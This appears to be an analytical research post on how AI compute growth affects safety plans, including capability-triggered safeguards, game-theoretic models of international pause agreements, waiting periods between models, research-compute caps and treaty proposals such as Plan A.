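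A trigger based on measured capability gives little warning if the safeguard takes a long time to build, so the company has to set it below the dangerous level by the amount capability will grow during construction. The table shows the horizon at which a company would have to start building a safeguard that takes 12 months and must be ready for a one-month horizon. The last row applies METR's doubled pace to the trend since 2023, which is rough because METR measured that pace on an index rather than on horizons.

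| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows to 2.5× a year | 12.3 months | 2.0× | 85 hours |
| Long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3× | 51 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 4.2 months | 7.1× | 24 hours |
| Twice the trend since 2023 | 2.1 months | 50× | 3 hours |

The company still has to assume a growth rate, but only for the next 12 months, when the steady, kinked and logistic compute curves barely differ. The current pace of progress matters a great deal, and the company can measure it.

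In the last row, work on the safeguard should have started in 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5 could already manage tasks of about five hours that November. If progress is that fast, a company that waits for the trigger will be late. It would need to have built the safeguard already, or be able to slow its own development until the safeguard was ready.

Better public measurements would make both kinds of plan easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. Compute allocation figures from several companies over a few years would show whether research compute or AI labour is driving the acceleration.

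## Pauses and pacing agreements while compute keeps growing

A pause in AI development stops companies from training stronger models, but chip factories keep working. If a country's compute grew 5× a year through a two-year pause, it would end with 25 times as much as it started with, compared with about six times as much at 2.5× a year. Anyone who broke the pause late could therefore move faster than someone who broke it early. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that stored-up compute produces a burst of progress only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without the restriction.

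### How growing compute wears down a pause

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* works out how long two rival countries would voluntarily keep to a 36-month pause. In the model, compute grows 4× a year and research capacity grows 2× a year.

One country, the follower, starts six months behind the other. It progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month:

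follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

If both countries respect the pause for a year, the gap stays the same but the follower's research capacity doubles. A secret programme started at that point would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take 5.74 months.

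The catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the programme and restart its own. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

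m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

As *w* shrinks, inspections have to become more effective, which costs money. Each country pays 27 × *m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. Monitoring at that limit prevents cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

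Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date from month 18.9 to month 31.8. By then, a cheater could not catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts on schedule. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. At the original cost, the date moves to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding.

All these dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which presents its proposals as tentative. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence. Those choices affect the date when cooperation fails, but catch-up time shrinks regardless.

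### Slower growth or a ceiling

Gan tested faster growth and found that if compute doubled every three months, cooperation would fail after month 10.9. The next table also covers slower growth. It uses different growth rates in Gan's equation for the follower's progress, with the follower's position at the start of the pause and the monitoring cost unchanged.

| Compute growth a year during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Cooperation lasts until |
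|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 11.6 months | 7.9 months | 4.9 months | About month 16 |
| 4× (Gan's assumption) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 2.5× | 12.9 months | 10.3 months | 8.0 months | The scheduled restart protects the leader |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | The scheduled restart protects the leader |

At 2.5× a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, compute grows slowly enough for a three-year pause to hold, but a five-year pause would fail at about month 31. With no growth, the catch-up time never changes, so compute growth doesn't limit how long a pause can last.

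The countries could agree on the pause first and cap their chips a year later. On the same inputs, the catch-up time stays above 6.89 months as long as each country's compute levels off below about 14 times its starting amount. At 4× a year, compute takes 23 months to grow that much.

Slowing only the follower's hardware helps less. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. In this model, protecting research secrets delays the follower more than tightening export controls does, because it assumes that most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. A follower that was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader, and could learn nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement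 to start at the original monitoring cost.

### How far to trust the model

The assumption that losing the lead is decisive may be too strong. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, at month 39.6. The model therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a military or cyber attack.

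Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Even before then, a cheater has a 68% chance of success under the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable. Each country would still race if it expected the other to.

Cooperation can fail when the risk of catastrophe is either too high or too low. The payoffs assume a 40% risk if both countries race, but the scenario behind the rest of the model implies 80%. Using the scenario's own risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader wouldn't resume racing even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to do so doesn't deter cheating. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk from racing, the gain from pausing is too small to justify monitoring,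 and cooperation ends almost at once.

Finally, Gan assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries agree. A real pause would change how much companies invest. They might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models, or just as many if customers were still waiting for service. Gan acknowledges that investment could change catch-up times during a treaty. Of the model's omissions, this one matters most for choosing a curve.

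The assumed compute growth of 4× a year matches Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, but a country's compute probably grows more like the world's stock of chips, at about 3× a year. That slower growth would lengthen the model's timelines a little.

### A wait before each new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

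During a wait of that length, compute grows 1.3× to 1.5× if it is growing 5× a year, and 1.16× to 1.25× if it is growing 2.5× a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute makes a model's time horizon 2.8 times as long. By that estimate, if the next training run grew in proportion, the extra compute would lengthen its model's horizon by 13–20% at the faster rate and 7–11% at the slower one. Compute growth during a single wait is therefore a minor problem on either curve.

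A larger problem is that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay can exceed the wait because every new model has to wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

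Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both 14 and 37 days are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued earlier in the autumn could greatly reduce the risk.

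### A cap on research compute

Compute growth matters more for the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable and the rest for customers, safety research and other work, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of AI research by about a year.

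The cap is a share of total compute, so the compute it allows grows with the total. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities before the cap, and the cap cuts that compute to less than a quarter of what it was. Capabilities compute returns to its previous level in 11 months if the company's total grows 5× a year, and in 19 months if it grows 2.5× a year.

Regulators could hold research compute constant by lowering the cap on research's share of compute every year. If compute grows 5× a year, the cap would fall from 15% to 3% after one year and 0.6% after two. Gan estimates that a leader whose research share stays below about 0.85% will eventually lose its lead to a rival that keeps racing. A country acting alone could therefore keep tightening the cap for only a year or two at that growth rate, but for three years at 2.5×, when the cap would still be about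 1%.

### What treaty proposals assume about chips

The most detailed treaty proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors count chips, training takes place only in audited data centres, and AI development pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts. The plan limits both chips and training but lets the stock of chips keep growing.

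Compute in Plan A grows along a kinked exponential, and a treaty partly sets the kink. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the plan's growth as 5× a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033 and 1.3× to 2× a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, quotes a rule limiting the production of robots and computing power to 4× annual growth. Companies would trade permits under the limit, which would be 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032.

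Whether that limit would restrain anyone depends on the growth curve. This calculation assumes that the limit applies to the total stock, that about 53 million H100-equivalents have been sold worldwide by the end of 2026, and that 72% of all chips go to the United States. If chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the American stock would reach almost 10 billion by the end of 2032, and the limit would halve it. If factory capacity holds sales growth to 1.7× a year, the stock would be about 1.4 billion, which is below the limit, so the permits would be worthless.

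Chip growth also makes inspection harder. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites an estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or about 265,000 H100-equivalents today. On the 2.5× path, the same share would be 67 million by the end of 2032, more than all the AI chips sold so far. To keep a secret project below a fixed size, inspectors would have to account for a larger percentage of chips every year.

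Ordinary computers could eventually become a loophole too. If consumer hardware production were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A's options would be to ration the hardware, redesign its chips so that they can't train AI, or both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Other proposals put their limits elsewhere:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), known as Plan S, would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Its measures include locating the AI chips that already exist so that inspectors can monitor them.
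- Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. This would control which countries get the chips and, like export controls, would need updating as chips improve.

A small hidden stock of chips could matter more under Plan S than under Plan A, because Plan S would allow legal projects so little progress. Plan A's weakness is instead that the legal stock itself becomes dangerous if the treaty fails.

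### When an agreement breaks down

Forethought calls the growing stock of compute "dry tinder". Under Plan A, compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast, progress would be 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A transition that would have taken a year at the 2030 pace could take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

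The research speedup in 2040 depends less on the growth path than on the assumed effect of compute. Under Plan A's range of growth after 2033, research would be about 240 to 1,600 times as fast. If factories held growth to 1.7× a year throughout the 2030s, it would be about 40 times as fast. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* puts the effect of a tenfold change in compute at 6×, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×. For a 10,000-fold rise in compute, that interval implies a speedup of 150× to 4,100×, while Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute implies 100×.

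Plan A addresses this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would lose that compute and be left with a smaller reserve proportional to its pre-deal share. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the data centres, because by then it would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild them, and with them much of the economy. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan describes in detail how to monitor and destroy compute but includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions.

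*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports the planners' own estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. It still favors letting compute grow, because governments can guard chips more easily than they can keep algorithms secret. Extra compute also lets developers reach a given capability with less efficient but safer methods, such as using models that reason in readable text.

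The review *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that a faster transition isn't necessarily more dangerous. If researchers spend the 2030s learning how to make AI safe, they would know more when the deal failed than they do now. This is a fair objection to judging the risk by speed alone, but it assumes that the safety research succeeds and that whoever breaks the deal uses it.

Forethought leans towards the reverse policy of freezing chip production and allowing slow progress in software. Software is more likely to leak to secret projects, but a government that froze chip production could allow more chips later if it found that safety required them, while persuading anyone to destroy existing chips would be much harder.
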